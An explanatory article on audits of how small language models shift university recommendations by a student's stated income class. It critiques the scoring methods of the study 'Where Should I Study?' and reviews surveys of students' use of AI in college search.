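# How a student's income class changes the universities that AI chatbots recommend

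## Class, college choice and advice from chatbots

Many students now ask a chatbot which universities to apply to, and the answer can depend on what they say about money. Researchers study this effect by comparing the universities a chatbot suggests to students from poor and rich families who make otherwise identical requests. Their work draws on studies of bias in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on older research into how family background affects where people study. There is still little direct evidence, and it is hard to interpret because a cheaper or less famous university is sometimes what a student with little money needs.

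*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) found that three small language models tended to recommend more prestigious universities to richer students. In the basic request, a student in the final year of a first degree who wants to do a master's gives a gender, a nationality and a financial background, and asks for three universities "where I have a good chance of acceptance". The study compared the recommendations when only the financial background changed, from "low-class" to "high-class". The student gives no grades or budget, and asks only about the chance of getting in, not about price.

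Some differences between the two answers would be harmless. A poorer student who gets the same three universities plus a note on scholarships has lost nothing. A chatbot that swaps an expensive university for a comparable one with low fees may have done what the student hoped for. *Tailoring* means adjusting advice to a constraint that the student has and wants taken into account. *Filtering*, the worrying case, means leaving out a university because of the student's class, even though the student could get in, afford it and benefit from it. Students will rarely notice filtering, since hardly anyone sends both versions of the message.

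A student who can't afford a university's *sticker price*, which is its published cost, may be able to afford its *net price*, which is what the student pays after grants and scholarships. For example, a university with a sticker price of $80,000 a year might charge a particular family $10,000, while a university with a sticker price of $30,000 and little aid to give charges the same family $25,000. Advice based on sticker prices would send that family to the university that costs them more.

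A student who follows such advice may *undermatch*, which means applying only to, or attending, universities less selective than their academic record would allow. For example, an applicant with the grades for a highly selective university who applies only to the nearest open-admission college is undermatching, whatever the reason. How much this harms the student is a separate empirical question.

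"Class" here means *socio-economic status* (SES), a person's position by income, parental education and occupation. A nurse with a degree and a lorry driver without one may earn the same, but their children still differ in SES. Audits of chatbots usually reduce SES to one label, such as "low-income". Recommendations show *tiering* when their average prestige differs systematically between these labels and the rest of the prompt is the same. For example, there would be tiering if "high-class" requests drew universities with an average place of 50 in the QS World University Rankings, a widely used league table, and matching "low-class" requests drew an average of 150. Tiering could come from filtering, tailoring or a mixture, and the averages alone don't show which.

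### How a chatbot produces a list

A language model recommends universities by generating text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, not by sorting a table of universities by fit. In training, a computer adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of writing. Further training makes it better at following requests. When a student's message comes in, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

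The model computes those scores from text that includes the student's own words, so "low-class" can change the odds of every university name that follows, much as the student's nationality can. This process doesn't require checking this year's fees or a programme's admission rate. Some chatbots also search the web, which may add current prices to the text, but a model can still answer from patterns learned in training, so a precise fee in the answer doesn't prove that the chatbot looked it up.

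Because each token is a draw, the same request can produce different lists. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens whose scores are one point apart. At a temperature of 1, it picks the lower-scoring token about 27% of the time. A lower temperature favours the higher-scoring token more heavily, but at 0.75, the setting that Shailya and colleagues used, the model still picks the other one about 21% of the time. Early choices also affect later ones. Once a list opens with Oxford, the next name is likely to be one that often appears alongside Oxford in print.

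### Why one pair of answers proves little

If each of the two messages is sent once and the lists differ, that shows almost nothing about the effect of class, because two copies of the same message might have produced lists that differed as much. Auditors usually address this with a *paired-prompt audit*, in which they send a model the same request many times, change only one attribute of the user, and compare the answers. For example, they might send the master's request a hundred times with each class label and compare the average rank of the recommended universities.

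Repeating each prompt makes real effects easier to distinguish from chance. Let $s$ be the typical spread in average rank between repeat runs of one prompt. If the auditor runs each version $n$ times, chance alone produces a gap of roughly $s\sqrt{2/n}$ between the two averages. That gap is about 1.4 times $s$ with one run of each version, which is enough to hide most real effects, and about 0.45 times $s$ with ten runs.

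For this reason, Shailya and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each model. They also combined each class label with 40 nationalities and three genders, so the basic request yielded 1,200 answers per class from each model. If the runs are independent, noise in the comparison between two classes falls to about 4% of $s$. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap in the overall averages, though it could still mislead someone who looked only at the ten runs for a single student profile.

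"Low-class" is an everyday insult as well as a label for a rough income bracket, and few students would describe themselves that way. Some of the shift in a list might come from the phrase's tone rather than the income it implies. Running the same prompt a thousand more times would measure the combined effect more precisely but wouldn't separate the two.

An audit also needs a control prompt that is identical except that it has no class label. In the earlier imaginary example, the averages were 50 for "high-class" and 150 for "low-class". If the unlabelled prompt averages 55, mentioning poverty makes the recommendations less prestigious, and a poor student would get more prestigious ones by not mentioning money. If it averages 145, mentioning wealth makes the recommendations more prestigious, and a poor student would gain almost nothing by not mentioning money. The gap between the classes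 is the same in both cases, but a developer would have to fix a different fault to close it.

Every request in the main test by Shailya and colleagues carries one of three class labels ("moderate" is the third). The test can therefore compare the classes but can't show which label changed the recommendations. The team also ran a smaller experiment that gave the models one attribute at a time, which comes closer to a control.

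### How many students ask

Surveys show that students' use of AI to search for colleges is growing quickly, but their estimates of how common it is differ. The most cited figures come from EAB, a consulting firm that sells recruitment services to colleges, which surveyed 5,095 US high-school students in October and November 2025. EAB's *How Students View and Use AI in College Search* (2026) reports that 46% of students had used AI tools to gather information about colleges, up from 26% in spring 2025. Among those who used AI in their search, 62% had used it to find colleges that suited them and 48% to discover colleges they might not know.

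EAB also reports that 18% of students had removed a college from their list because of AI results, but it does not say which group of students the percentage is based on. If the 18% refers only to students who used AI in their search, it comes to about one in twelve of all the students surveyed, well below the "one in five" reported in news coverage. The sample was 72% female and mostly in the last year of school, so it is not representative of American high school students. The spring figure of 26%, as EAB described it at the time, counted chatbots on colleges' own websites as well as ChatGPT, so it would include a student who asked a college's chatbot about a deadline.

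EAB's *The New Path to Enrollment* (2026), a newer and larger survey than the autumn one that found 46%, found that only 26% had used AI in their college search, up from 14% a year earlier. EAB attributes the difference between the two surveys to timing. It questioned 9,516 people in February and March 2026, but they had been due to start college in 2025, so most had done their searching before the autumn survey began. Independent figures support that explanation. Carnegie's *Summer Research Series* (2025) put use among graduating seniors at 4% in 2023, 10% in 2024 and 23% in 2025. About a quarter therefore seems right for students who left school in 2025.

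The figure for later students is less certain. OHO's *Four in Ten Students Already Ask AI About Colleges*, a small consultancy survey from March 2026, found that 40% of students actively researching colleges asked AI about them. Firms such as EAB now also sell colleges help appearing in AI answers, so they have some interest in reporting high use.

Only the newer EAB survey breaks down its results by income. Students from households earning more than $120,000 were more likely than those from households earning under $60,000 to use AI several times a day (12.6% against 7.4%), to rate themselves advanced or expert users (31% against 22%) and to have used it for over a year (57% against 41%). In the college search itself, EAB found only one statistically significant difference in how the income groups used AI. Richer students were more likely to use it to prepare applications, such as by writing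 essays.

That last result seems to conflict with Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026), which covers a review of tens of thousands of essays at one selective college. Richer students may be more willing to report using AI, or they may use it in ways that leave less trace in the final text. Neither source shows how often poor and rich students ask a chatbot for a list of colleges, though the EAB result gives some reason to doubt that it is mainly well-off students who do so.

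Parents also use AI to research colleges, and the practice extends beyond the United States. EAB's *More than Half of Parents Use AI to Research Colleges* (2026) reports that 57% of 2,515 US parents of high-school students had used AI to evaluate colleges for their children. In Britain, 48% of AI users surveyed for *The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (2026), a report by UCAS, which runs the country's shared application system, had used it to explore higher education. In China, Zhang's *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (2026) cites the market researcher iiMedia's figure that 78.4% of candidates for the gaokao, the national entrance exam, had used AI to search for universities or draft application plans.

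UCAS also asked students who had used AI to explore higher education what would make them drop a university from their shortlist. Only 8% chose a negative response from AI, against 48% for a bad open day and 25% for a fall of ten places in a league table. This suggests that a chatbot's criticism would put few of these students off a university. But tiering would influence students by leaving universities out of the chatbot's answers, and a university that is never mentioned may not reach the shortlist at all.

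Some students mention money when they ask chatbots about colleges. One told EAB they had asked for Californian colleges with computer engineering that would "work with my parents' income". Another asked for recommendations based on information the chatbot already had about them, so any hints of class in earlier chats could have affected the answer.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a College Planner for ChatGPT for Teens in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. ChatGPT for Teens is the version that OpenAI applies by default to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. The planner tracks application deadlines, financial aid steps, scholarships and fee waivers, according to Revell (2026) in *OpenAI launches college planner in ChatGPT for Teens to track applications*. Keeping track of scholarships and fee waivers might well help a poor student see that a college can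 cost less than its listed price.

### Students without a counsellor

The students who could gain most from such help are often the least able to check it. Almost a quarter of US schools had no counsellor in 2021–22, according to federal data cited in The Markup's *AI Chatbots Can Cushion the High School Counselor Shortage*. California had one counsellor for every 464 students when ChatGPT appeared, while the American School Counselor Association recommends one for every 250. Marcus Strother, who runs a mentoring charity in the state, told The Markup that young people in low-income areas, particularly young people of colour, mostly don't get to meet adults who could give them opportunities, and that an AI career coach is far better than nothing.

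Some counsellors who spoke to EAB agree, pointing out that good guidance has always gone to students with well-staffed schools, private advisers or college-educated parents, and that a chatbot could bring some of it to a first-generation student in a rural district. Madeleine Rhyneer, a vice president at EAB, makes a similar case in an interview for *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?* (Prothero, 2026), but worries about students who give a chatbot's advice more weight than that of their families, counsellors or teachers. Students who have none of those advisers will find this hard to avoid.

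In the UCAS survey, 73% of AI users had received wrong information from a chatbot, and they described checking it against official sources such as university websites. None of these surveys shows whether students without a counsellor check less, or less well. A university's website can correct a wrong fee or deadline, but only for a university the student already has in mind. To find out that a chatbot has left out a university that would have admitted them and cost them less, students generally need someone who knows both them and the alternatives.

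## How prestige and accessibility are scored

To compare the thousands of lists of universities that an audit produces, an auditor has to turn them into numbers. Shailya and colleagues score recommendations from 0 to 1 on each of reputation, accessibility and fit with the student's subject. Each score depends on a choice about what makes a recommendation good, and some of those choices affect the comparison between rich and poor students.

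### From rank to reputation score

The reputation score measures prestige. For a university $u$ at place $R_u$ in the 2024 QS ranking, it is

$$Rep(u) = \frac{1200 - R_u}{1199}$$

The top university in the QS ranking scores 1 for prestige, and the university in 1,200th place scores 0. Universities that are ranked lower or not ranked by QS also score 0. The team's list had 1,503 universities, so about 300 ranked universities get the same score as unranked ones.

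Rearranging the formula turns a score back into a rank. A score of 0.964 corresponds to 44th place and a score of 0.572 to 514th. These scores are close to one model's averages for its "high-class" and "low-class" recommendations. The lower average doesn't by itself show that most of the universities recommended to poorer students ranked near 514th.

That conclusion could be badly wrong. If 59% of the suggestions were for a university in 44th place and the other 41% were counted as unranked, the average would also be 0.57 (0.59 × 0.964). Then most of the poorer students' suggestions would be just as prestigious as the richer students'. The rest might be weak universities, good specialist schools, or universities on the QS list whose names were spelled unusually and failed to match, if the auditor didn't catch them.

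Averaging also hides the range of universities in a single list. A list of universities ranked 44th, 514th and 984th has the same average score as a list of three universities ranked 514th, but only the first gives the student an ambitious option and a fallback.

One way to score prestige is to count how often a model names a top university. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Gupta and Ranjan in which top-ranked institutions received 72% of the models' suggestions, though they account for under 9% of real enrolment. This count doesn't show what happens below the cut-off, so it works best alongside the average prestige of the suggestions and the share that are unranked.

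Another weakness of the reputation score is that it gives every place in the ranking equal weight. Falling from 1st to 50th lowers a university's score by 0.04, the same as falling from 1,001st to 1,050th, though most applicants would care far more about the first drop. If a model recommended top-ten universities to rich students and universities ranked around 50th to poor students, the two groups' reputation scores would barely differ.

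The formula also needs an exact rank, which QS doesn't always give. According to QS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, QS groups universities into bands, normally 50 or 100 places wide, once the differences between them become too small for individual positions to be fair. The definition of the reputation score doesn't specify which number in a band to use, and in a band of 100 places the choice can change the score by up to 0.08. An auditor could instead use the overall scores behind the ranks, which would also preserve the size of the gaps between universities. But according to its *Sample size* page, QS publishes those scores only down to a certain point, such as 500th place.

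### What the ranking measures

Mahidol University's *QS Ranking Methodology* lists the weights for the 2024 edition. Academic reputation counts for 30%, citations per academic staff member for 20%, employer reputation for 15% and the ratio of staff to students for 10%. International staff, international students, international research links, employment outcomes and sustainability count for 5% each. QS says its method has been stable since that edition.

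Reputation, measured by surveys of academics and employers, makes up almost half of the ranking. Academics can't vote for their own university, and votes from abroad count for more than votes from the same country (Ross, 2026, *Unwinding reputation in the rankings*). This favors universities that foreign researchers have heard of over those that local employers trust but few foreign academics know.

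Teaching has little direct influence on the result. The staff ratio comes closest to measuring it, but a well-staffed department can still teach badly. In an older guide to its method, QS accepted that academics may not be able to judge teaching at other institutions well. None of the nine indicators covers how many students finish their degrees, what they pay, or how those from poor families do afterwards. Ross adds that an overall score can hide large differences between subjects, which matters a lot to someone choosing a master's programme.

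A strong university can score 0 because QS doesn't rank it. To be ranked, a university must teach both undergraduates and postgraduates, in at least two broad faculty areas (QS, 2026). London Business School admits only postgraduates, so a suggestion to take a master's in finance there would score 0. A university must also be in the top 20% worldwide for academic reputation and have published at least 100 papers in indexed journals or similar outlets over five years. QS assesses more than 8,000 institutions and ranks about 1,500, while *UniRank* (2026) puts the world total at over 30,000. About 95% of the world's institutions therefore score 0, whether or not they would suit the student.

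A ranking can also differ from what a poorer student stands to gain. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2017), in *Mobility Report Cards*, used tax records to follow American students into their early thirties. For each college, they calculated the share of students who came from the poorest fifth of families and the share of those students who reached the top fifth of earners. Multiplying the two gives the college's mobility rate:

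| | Students from the poorest fifth | Of these, share reaching the top fifth | Mobility rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stony Brook, a state university in New York | 16.4% | 51% | 8.4% |
| "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the Ivy League, Chicago, Stanford, MIT and Duke) | 3.8% | almost 60% | 2.2% |

The mobility rate measures how many poor students a college both admits and moves up the income scale, not an individual student's chances. The middle column is more relevant to a poor student with offers from both kinds of college, and the gap there is less than ten percentage points. Prestige matters more for reaching the very highest incomes. At elite private universities, 13% of the poorest students reached the top 1% of earners, a far higher share than at any college that was much more open to poor students.

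Chetty and colleagues caution that these figures don't isolate the effect of the college, because students who get into different colleges already differ. The figures also cover people born around 1980 who went to college in the United States, not today's applicants for master's degrees abroad. Still, they give reason to doubt that a drop of several hundred places in a ranking means an equally large drop in a student's prospects.

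### Accessibility as distance

Shailya and colleagues measure accessibility by distance:

$$Acc(s,u) = e^{-\lambda d}$$

Here $d$ is the distance in kilometres between the capital of the student's country and the capital of the university's country. $\lambda$ controls how quickly the score falls as that distance grows. It is 0.0001 for high-class students, 0.0005 for middle-class students and 0.001 for low-class students. The idea comes from transport research, where people tend to use a place less the farther away it is.

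| Distance between capitals | High-class | Middle | Low-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km (same country) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3,000 km | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 7,000 km | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| 12,000 km | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.000006 |

The accessibility score uses a different value of $\lambda$ for each income class, so the same distance can produce different scores. If a model recommended one university 3,000 km away to every student, its accessibility score would be 0.74 for rich students and 0.05 for poor ones, even though it treated them identically. A difference between the class averages therefore reflects both the universities the model chose and the scoring rule. An auditor could separate the two by using one value of $\lambda$ for everyone or by reporting the distances.

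The same score also represents different distances for different income classes. The score halves about every 6,900 km for a high-class student and about every 700 km for a low-class one. Since a university 3,000 km or more from home scores at most 0.05 for a low-class student, that student's average is close to the share of suggestions in the home country, plus some credit for neighbouring countries. A high-class student's average could be 0.5 even if no suggested university were within 6,000 km of home.

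No two capitals are more than about 20,000 km apart, so with the stated $\lambda$ a high-class score can't fall below about 0.135. Yet one reported high-class average, for the model Gemma, is 0.125. The team may have used a different $\lambda$, or counted some suggestions as 0, for example when they couldn't tell which country a university was in.

The stated $\lambda$ values also miss one of the targets Shailya and colleagues set. The formula meets their targets for high-class students, who should score above 0.7 within 3,000 km, and low-class students, who should score below 0.2 beyond 12,000 km. They wanted middle-class students to score between 0.2 and 0.6 at distances of 6,000 to 8,000 km, but those scores fall from 0.05 to 0.02 over that range. Meeting the target would require a $\lambda$ between roughly 0.00009 and 0.0002, which includes the value they gave to high-class students.

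The team acknowledges that these values aren't based on real financial or visa barriers and were chosen partly to make the scores vary enough. It argues that distance is a workable substitute when data on living costs and visas are missing, and cites three works that use it in a similar way. One of the three is credited to "Jane Doe and John Smith", which look like placeholder names, so I would give that citation little weight.

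Measuring distance between capitals also produces odd results. Any university in the student's own country gets the maximum score of 1, however far away it is. For a student in San Diego, a university in Hawaii scores 1 even though it is about 4,000 km away. A university just across the border in Tijuana is scored on the distance from Washington to Mexico City, about 3,000 km, and gets 0.05 if the student is in the low income class.

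Research on real students supports part of the idea behind the formula, that the same distance can be a bigger obstacle for a poorer student. *Distance to Degrees* (Acton, Cortes and colleagues, 2025) found that lower-income high-school graduates in Texas who lived far from a community college tended not to enrol in college at all. *Distance to Opportunity* (Acton, Cortes and Morales, 2024) found that students who weren't economically disadvantaged mainly went to four-year colleges instead when they lived far from a community college. Both papers use enrolment data to estimate the effect of distance rather than setting it by hand. But "far" in *Distance to Degrees* means a drive of 30 minutes or more, and the capital-to-capital measure counts every such journey as zero.

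### Distance, price and the chance of getting in

Distance is only one meaning of accessibility. A university can also be accessible because its net price is low or because the student has a good chance of getting in. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), an audit of simulated admissions decisions, sorts American colleges into three groups that accept under 15%, 15–30% and 30–50% of applicants. An acceptance rate is only a rough guide to an individual's chances, which can be much better or worse than average depending on the strength of the application.

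The three meanings can point to different universities. Suppose a low-class student from Ghana is considering three imaginary master's programmes, and the net price includes travel and living costs:

| Programme | Accessibility score | Net price per year | Applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Ghana, with no funding | 1 | $4,000 | 30% |
| In Nigeria, with a small grant | 0.39 | $6,000 | 70% |
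| In Canada, with full funding | 0.0002 | $0 | 5% |

The Ghanaian programme is the most accessible by distance, the Canadian one by price and the Nigerian one by chance of admission. If the student can't find $4,000, they could attend only the Canadian programme, which has the worst accessibility score. A sensible adviser might suggest applying to Canada and also looking for funding to study nearer home in case the application fails.

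None of the audit's three scores measures the chance of admission, although the basic request is about that chance. The team could hardly have estimated it without grades. A model that followed the request literally might suggest less selective universities to everyone, and it would get a lower reputation score as a result.

### Putting the scores together

Shailya and colleagues classify a model's strategy by the reputation and accessibility of its suggestions. A model whose suggestions have high reputation and low accessibility is "Prestige-Seeking", and one with the opposite pattern is "Constraint-Adherent". A "Balanced" model does reasonably well on both, which the team thinks models should do.

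The labels have no numerical cut-offs, and they share the problems of the accessibility score. For example, a list of three top-20 universities, each 3,000 km from home, has an accessibility score of 0.74 for a high-class student and looks Balanced. The same list scores 0.05 for a low-class student and looks Prestige-Seeking. The name "Constraint-Adherent" is also too broad, since the only constraint it reflects is distance. A list with that label might contain three expensive local universities with no financial aid.

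The third score, for subject fit, compares the student's interests with the recommended programmes using five broad subject areas. It divides the number of areas that the two have in common by the number that appear in either. If a student's only interest is engineering and a programme falls under both engineering and natural sciences, the score is 1/2. A separate language model assigned the areas to the programmes, with some manual checking.

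The team then defines a combined score, the Demographic Representation Score (DRS), as a weighted average of all three. With the equal weights that the team says it used, it is

$$DRS = \frac{Acc + Rep + Acad}{3}$$

where $Acad$ is subject fit. An average like this can hide tiering completely. Suppose a model's suggestions for rich students score 0.9 for reputation, 0.2 for accessibility and 0.6 for subject fit, and its suggestions for poor students score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. Both sets have a combined score of 0.57. But the typical reputation score has fallen from the equivalent of 121st place to that of 481st, and only the separate scores reveal it.

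Llama's combined scores for the highest and lowest classes differ by less than 0.01, even though its reputation score fell by 0.11 from the highest class to the lowest and its accessibility score rose by 0.09. Anyone who looked only at the combined score would conclude that class made almost no difference.

A more serious problem is that the combined score can reward tiering. For example, a student might be choosing between a university at home ranked 700th and one 7,000 km away ranked 10th, with the same subject fit. The home university scores 0.42 for reputation and 1 for accessibility, a total of 1.42. The distant one scores 0.99 for reputation, and adding its accessibility score gives a total of 1.49 for a high-class student but only 0.99 for a low-class one. To get the highest combined score, a model would have to recommend the 10th-ranked university to the high-class student and the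 700th-ranked one to the low-class student, even if the distant university offered the low-class student full funding.

Shailya and colleagues suggest that developers use the score to check new versions of their systems, and they treat a high value as a sign of well-tailored advice. A developer who followed that suggestion could end up training a chatbot to produce the pattern the study criticises.

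The published combined scores don't follow the formula either. For Gemma and Mistral, they average reputation and accessibility and leave out subject fit. Llama's combined score also leaves out subject fit, but it is 0.39 in the main results table, where the sum is still divided by three, and 0.58 in another table in the same paper, where it is divided by two. Llama therefore scores lower than Mistral's 0.46 in the main table, but higher when both scores are calculated the same way. The separate reputation and accessibility scores don't have this error, so they are safer for comparing the models.

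## What happens to university lists when the stated class changes

Shailya and colleagues found that high-class students were recommended more prestigious universities than low-class students. The gap was very large in one of their three models and much smaller in the other two. It is less clear which universities the models recommended to poorer students instead, or whether the gap came from less prestigious recommendations for poor students or more prestigious ones for rich students.

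### The models and the request

The three models were Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Gemma-7B from Google and Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral AI. Each has roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so each can run on a single modest graphics card. The team chose models of similar size so that size wouldn't explain differences between them, and argued that small models are more practical for real chatbots. The team ran the models without web search, so every suggestion came from patterns learned in training.

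The 360 student profiles combine three genders (male, female and transgender), three income classes and 40 nationalities, including Nigeria, India, the United States and Tonga. The basic request mentions no grades or subject, so the profiles differ only in these three labels. This makes the effect of class easier to isolate, but it also makes the request unlike most real ones, in which a student might mention other relevant details, such as a first-class degree in chemistry.

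### Prestige by class

The table gives the average reputation score for each class, with the equivalent place in the QS ranking in brackets.

| Model | High-class | Moderate-class | Low-class | Fall from high to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.9638 (44th) | 0.6701 (397th) | 0.5726 (513th) | 41% |
| Llama | 0.9044 (116th) | 0.8460 (186th) | 0.7932 (249th) | 12% |
| Gemma | 0.6543 (415th) | 0.5711 (515th) | 0.5513 (539th) | 16% |

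The paper reports a 41% fall for Mistral and adds that the pattern holds across models. All three models do show a fall, but the other two falls are less than half as large as Mistral's. The choice of model can also matter more than class. Llama's suggestions for low-class students were more prestigious on average than Gemma's for high-class students.

In Mistral and Gemma, at least three quarters of the fall comes between the high and moderate classes, and the moderate and low classes get fairly similar scores. Llama's fall is split almost equally between the high-to-moderate and moderate-to-low steps.

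These averages have no error bars. The team notes that ten runs per prompt would let it calculate the spread, but it left this out of the tables for brevity. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so if the 1,200 answers in each class are independent, the standard error of the gap between two classes is at most about 0.02. The smallest gap between the high and low classes, Gemma's 0.10, is five times that.

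The answers may not be independent, because ten runs of one prompt can produce much the same list. If the ten lists were always identical, each class would have only 120 separate answers and the bound would rise to about 0.065. Mistral's gap of 0.39 would still be far too large to be due to chance, but Llama's and Gemma's would be less certain. The real error is probably well below this bound, because every class includes the same nationalities and genders.

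The gender averages, too, suggest that chance alone does not often produce gaps of 0.10. Each gender also has 1,200 answers per model, and the largest gap between genders is 0.07 in Mistral, 0.03 in Gemma and 0.02 in Llama. The gaps are this small even though they include any real effect of gender as well as chance.

For each model, the reputation scores also have the same mean across the three classes as across the three genders, as they should if both groupings cover the same answers. The subject-fit scores do not, with Llama's averaging 0.63 across the classes but 0.70 across the genders. Low-class students got the worst subject fit in all three models, 0.03 to 0.04 below high-class students, but I would put little weight on so small a difference when the table's averages are inconsistent.

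### Famous names and zeros

Gemma's average for low-class students is equivalent to 539th place, but judging by another table in the paper, it seems to have rarely named universities ranked near there. The team scored how close each model's suggestions in a country came to the top of that country's ranked universities, weighting each university by how often the model named it. Gemma scored 0.97 for the United States and 0.99 for the United Kingdom. Given the length of the QS list, the American universities it named must have averaged about 41st in the world or better, and the British ones about 20th or better.

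American and British universities made up 52–80% of suggestions across the models, according to the paper. Even at 52%, such highly ranked universities would contribute 0.50 to Gemma's overall average of 0.59. The remaining suggestions would have to average below 0.19, or about 975th place. If the share were above 61%, the figures would be consistent only if some American or British suggestions had scored 0 because the team couldn't find them in the ranking.

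Gemma's answers therefore look like a mixture of very famous universities and suggestions that scored at or near 0. If the famous ones scored 0.97 and all the others scored 0, a rise in the share of zeros from 33% for high-class students to 43% for low-class students would be enough to produce the whole gap.

Some of those zeros may reflect failed name matches rather than obscure universities. If Mistral often suggested one university to low-class students and wrote its name in a form that the team's software didn't recognise, that error would account for part of the largest gap in the study. The team could test this by publishing the share of suggestions in each class that had no rank.

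### When class is the only clue

Shailya and colleagues published the most common answers to the shorter prompts that gave just one attribute of the student. They didn't report how often each answer came up or publish reputation scores for these prompts.

| The only attribute given | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-class | Boston University | Edinburgh | University of Texas at Austin |
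| Moderate-class | Chicago | Edinburgh | UCLA |
| High-class | Oxford | Oxford | Stanford |
| Male | Boston University | Cambridge | MIT |
| Female | Boston University | Edinburgh | MIT |
| Transgender | UC Berkeley | Edinburgh | Michigan |
| Nationality (all combined) | Oxford | Edinburgh | UC Berkeley |

In every model, the most common suggestion for high-class students was more prestigious than the one for low-class students. But the suggestions for low-class students are still famous research universities. Edinburgh and Texas are well inside the QS top 100, and Boston University is around 100th.

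The changes in this table are also much too small to explain the main result for Mistral. Replacing Stanford with Texas lowers the reputation score by less than 0.05, while Mistral's average in the full test fell by 0.39. The rest of the fall must come from less common suggestions, the way class combines with nationality and gender, or names that scored 0.

When the stated class changed from low to high, the most common programme also changed, from public policy to economics for Gemma, from data science to finance for Llama, and from computer science to engineering management for Mistral. The student names no subject, so the model has to pick one, and universities known for finance aren't always known for data science. Some of the change in universities could therefore result from the change in subject. That would still be an effect of class, but a different one from steering poor students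 away from prestigious universities.

### Moving the poor down or the rich up

The prompts that gave only gender or only nationality don't mention class, so the answers to them can serve as a rough control. Based on those answers, the explanation seems to be different for each model.

Llama seems to have recommended a more prestigious university to students described as high-class. It most often suggested Oxford for them, and Edinburgh for low-class and moderate-class students. Edinburgh was also its most common suggestion when the prompt gave only a nationality, including for each of the six nationalities the team lists separately (American, British, Chinese, Nigerian, Indian and Cuban).

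Mistral's results look more like a downgrade for poorer students. With no class in the prompt, it most often suggested MIT to men and women, and UC Berkeley across nationalities. Stanford, its top suggestion for high-class students, is about as prestigious as those two. UCLA and Texas, its top suggestions for moderate-class and low-class students, rank lower. But Mistral's default also depended on nationality. It most often suggested Manchester to Nigerians and the University of Illinois to Indians, so some students got lower-ranked suggestions even when the prompt gave no class.

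Gemma's top recommendation was Boston University for low-class students and for both men and women, but Oxford for high-class students and across nationalities. It therefore moved high-class students up relative to the gender prompts, but low-class students down relative to the nationality prompts.

These results use only the most common answer to each prompt. The table would look the same whether Edinburgh led Oxford by one answer for low-class students and trailed by one for high-class students, or led and trailed by wide margins.

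The moderate class in the main test isn't a neutral control. When class was the only attribute, Mistral's favourite for moderate-class students was already less prestigious than its usual favourites when the prompt didn't mention class. Using the moderate class as the control would make Mistral's high-class students look like the exception, since most of the fall comes between those two classes. But that fall could instead mean that Mistral lowered its suggestions for anyone who wasn't rich.

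A proper control would use the full request without the class phrase. Running it ten times for each of 120 profiles on three models would produce 3,600 answers. The team estimates that its 32,400 answers took 45 to 50 hours of graphics-card time, so the control would have taken about five hours.

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), a newer study, did include a control, though it tested ratings of students and not lists of universities. Six models rated students on a four-point scale in several counselling situations. When the models had little other information, they rated low-income students 0.42 below the control in college counselling and affluent students 0.47 above it. In graduation planning, the differences were 0.59 below and 0.39 above. Models can therefore lower ratings for poor students and raise them for affluent students at the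 same time, and correcting only the treatment of poor students would leave about half of the gap between the two groups in college counselling.

### Do poorer students get nearer universities?

Shailya and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models recommend more prestigious but less practical universities to high-class students, and the reverse to low-class students. The average accessibility score rises as class falls, but only by 0.02 in Gemma, 0.05 in Mistral and 0.09 in Llama. The scores also look wrong, partly because Gemma's high-class average is lower than the stated formula allows.

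The first two columns of scores below are rough estimates for a model that ignores class and suggests only American universities, or only British ones, to every student. They cover the audit's 40 nationalities and use the stated $\lambda$ for each class. The other columns are the scores the team reported.

| Class | Only American universities | Only British universities | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
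|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Moderate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Low | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

If a chatbot recommended the same list to every class, its score would fall steeply as class rose, but the reported scores rise slightly. The scores for high-class students are also surprisingly low. If at least 52% of the universities suggested to these students were American or British, those suggestions alone should have brought the average to about 0.24, but Gemma and Mistral score well below that.

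Scoring unmatched universities as 0 would help explain the low averages for high-class students. But zeros would also pull down the averages for low-class students, which are higher than a list of American or British universities would score. The models would have to suggest many more universities in or near the home country to low-class students to produce the reported pattern.

The team may instead have used a single $\lambda$ for everyone. With 0.0005, the stated value for the moderate class, an all-American list would score about 0.09 and an all-British one about 0.16, whatever the student's class. All three of Gemma's scores fall between those values, and Mistral's aren't far off. This is only a guess from the pattern of the scores, but the code that produced the table would show whether it is right. Shailya and colleagues link to a public code repository.

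At least one accessibility score also seems to be a typing error. Gemma's average for female students appears as 0.1728, but both its overall average and its combined score for women imply about 0.133.

The wrong $\lambda$ wouldn't affect the prestige result, because the reputation score uses only the QS rank. Zeros for unmatched universities could affect both results, as explained above. The evidence for the trade-off is weaker, whichever $\lambda$ values the team used. If it used the stated values, the accessibility scores reflect both the models' behaviour and the scoring rule. If it used one value for everyone, low-class students did get somewhat nearer universities, but for Mistral the change was tiny compared with the loss of prestige.

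Mistral's suggestions for low-class students still scored 0.57 for reputation and only 0.20 for accessibility, so the paper overstates the change when it says the recommendations invert for these students.

### Elite universities by default

The lists for high-class students aren't necessarily good advice. Oxford and Stanford are odd suggestions for a student who has given no grades and wants a good chance of acceptance. Prompts that didn't state a class also mostly produced universities of this kind, which suggests that the models lean towards famous universities whoever is asking.

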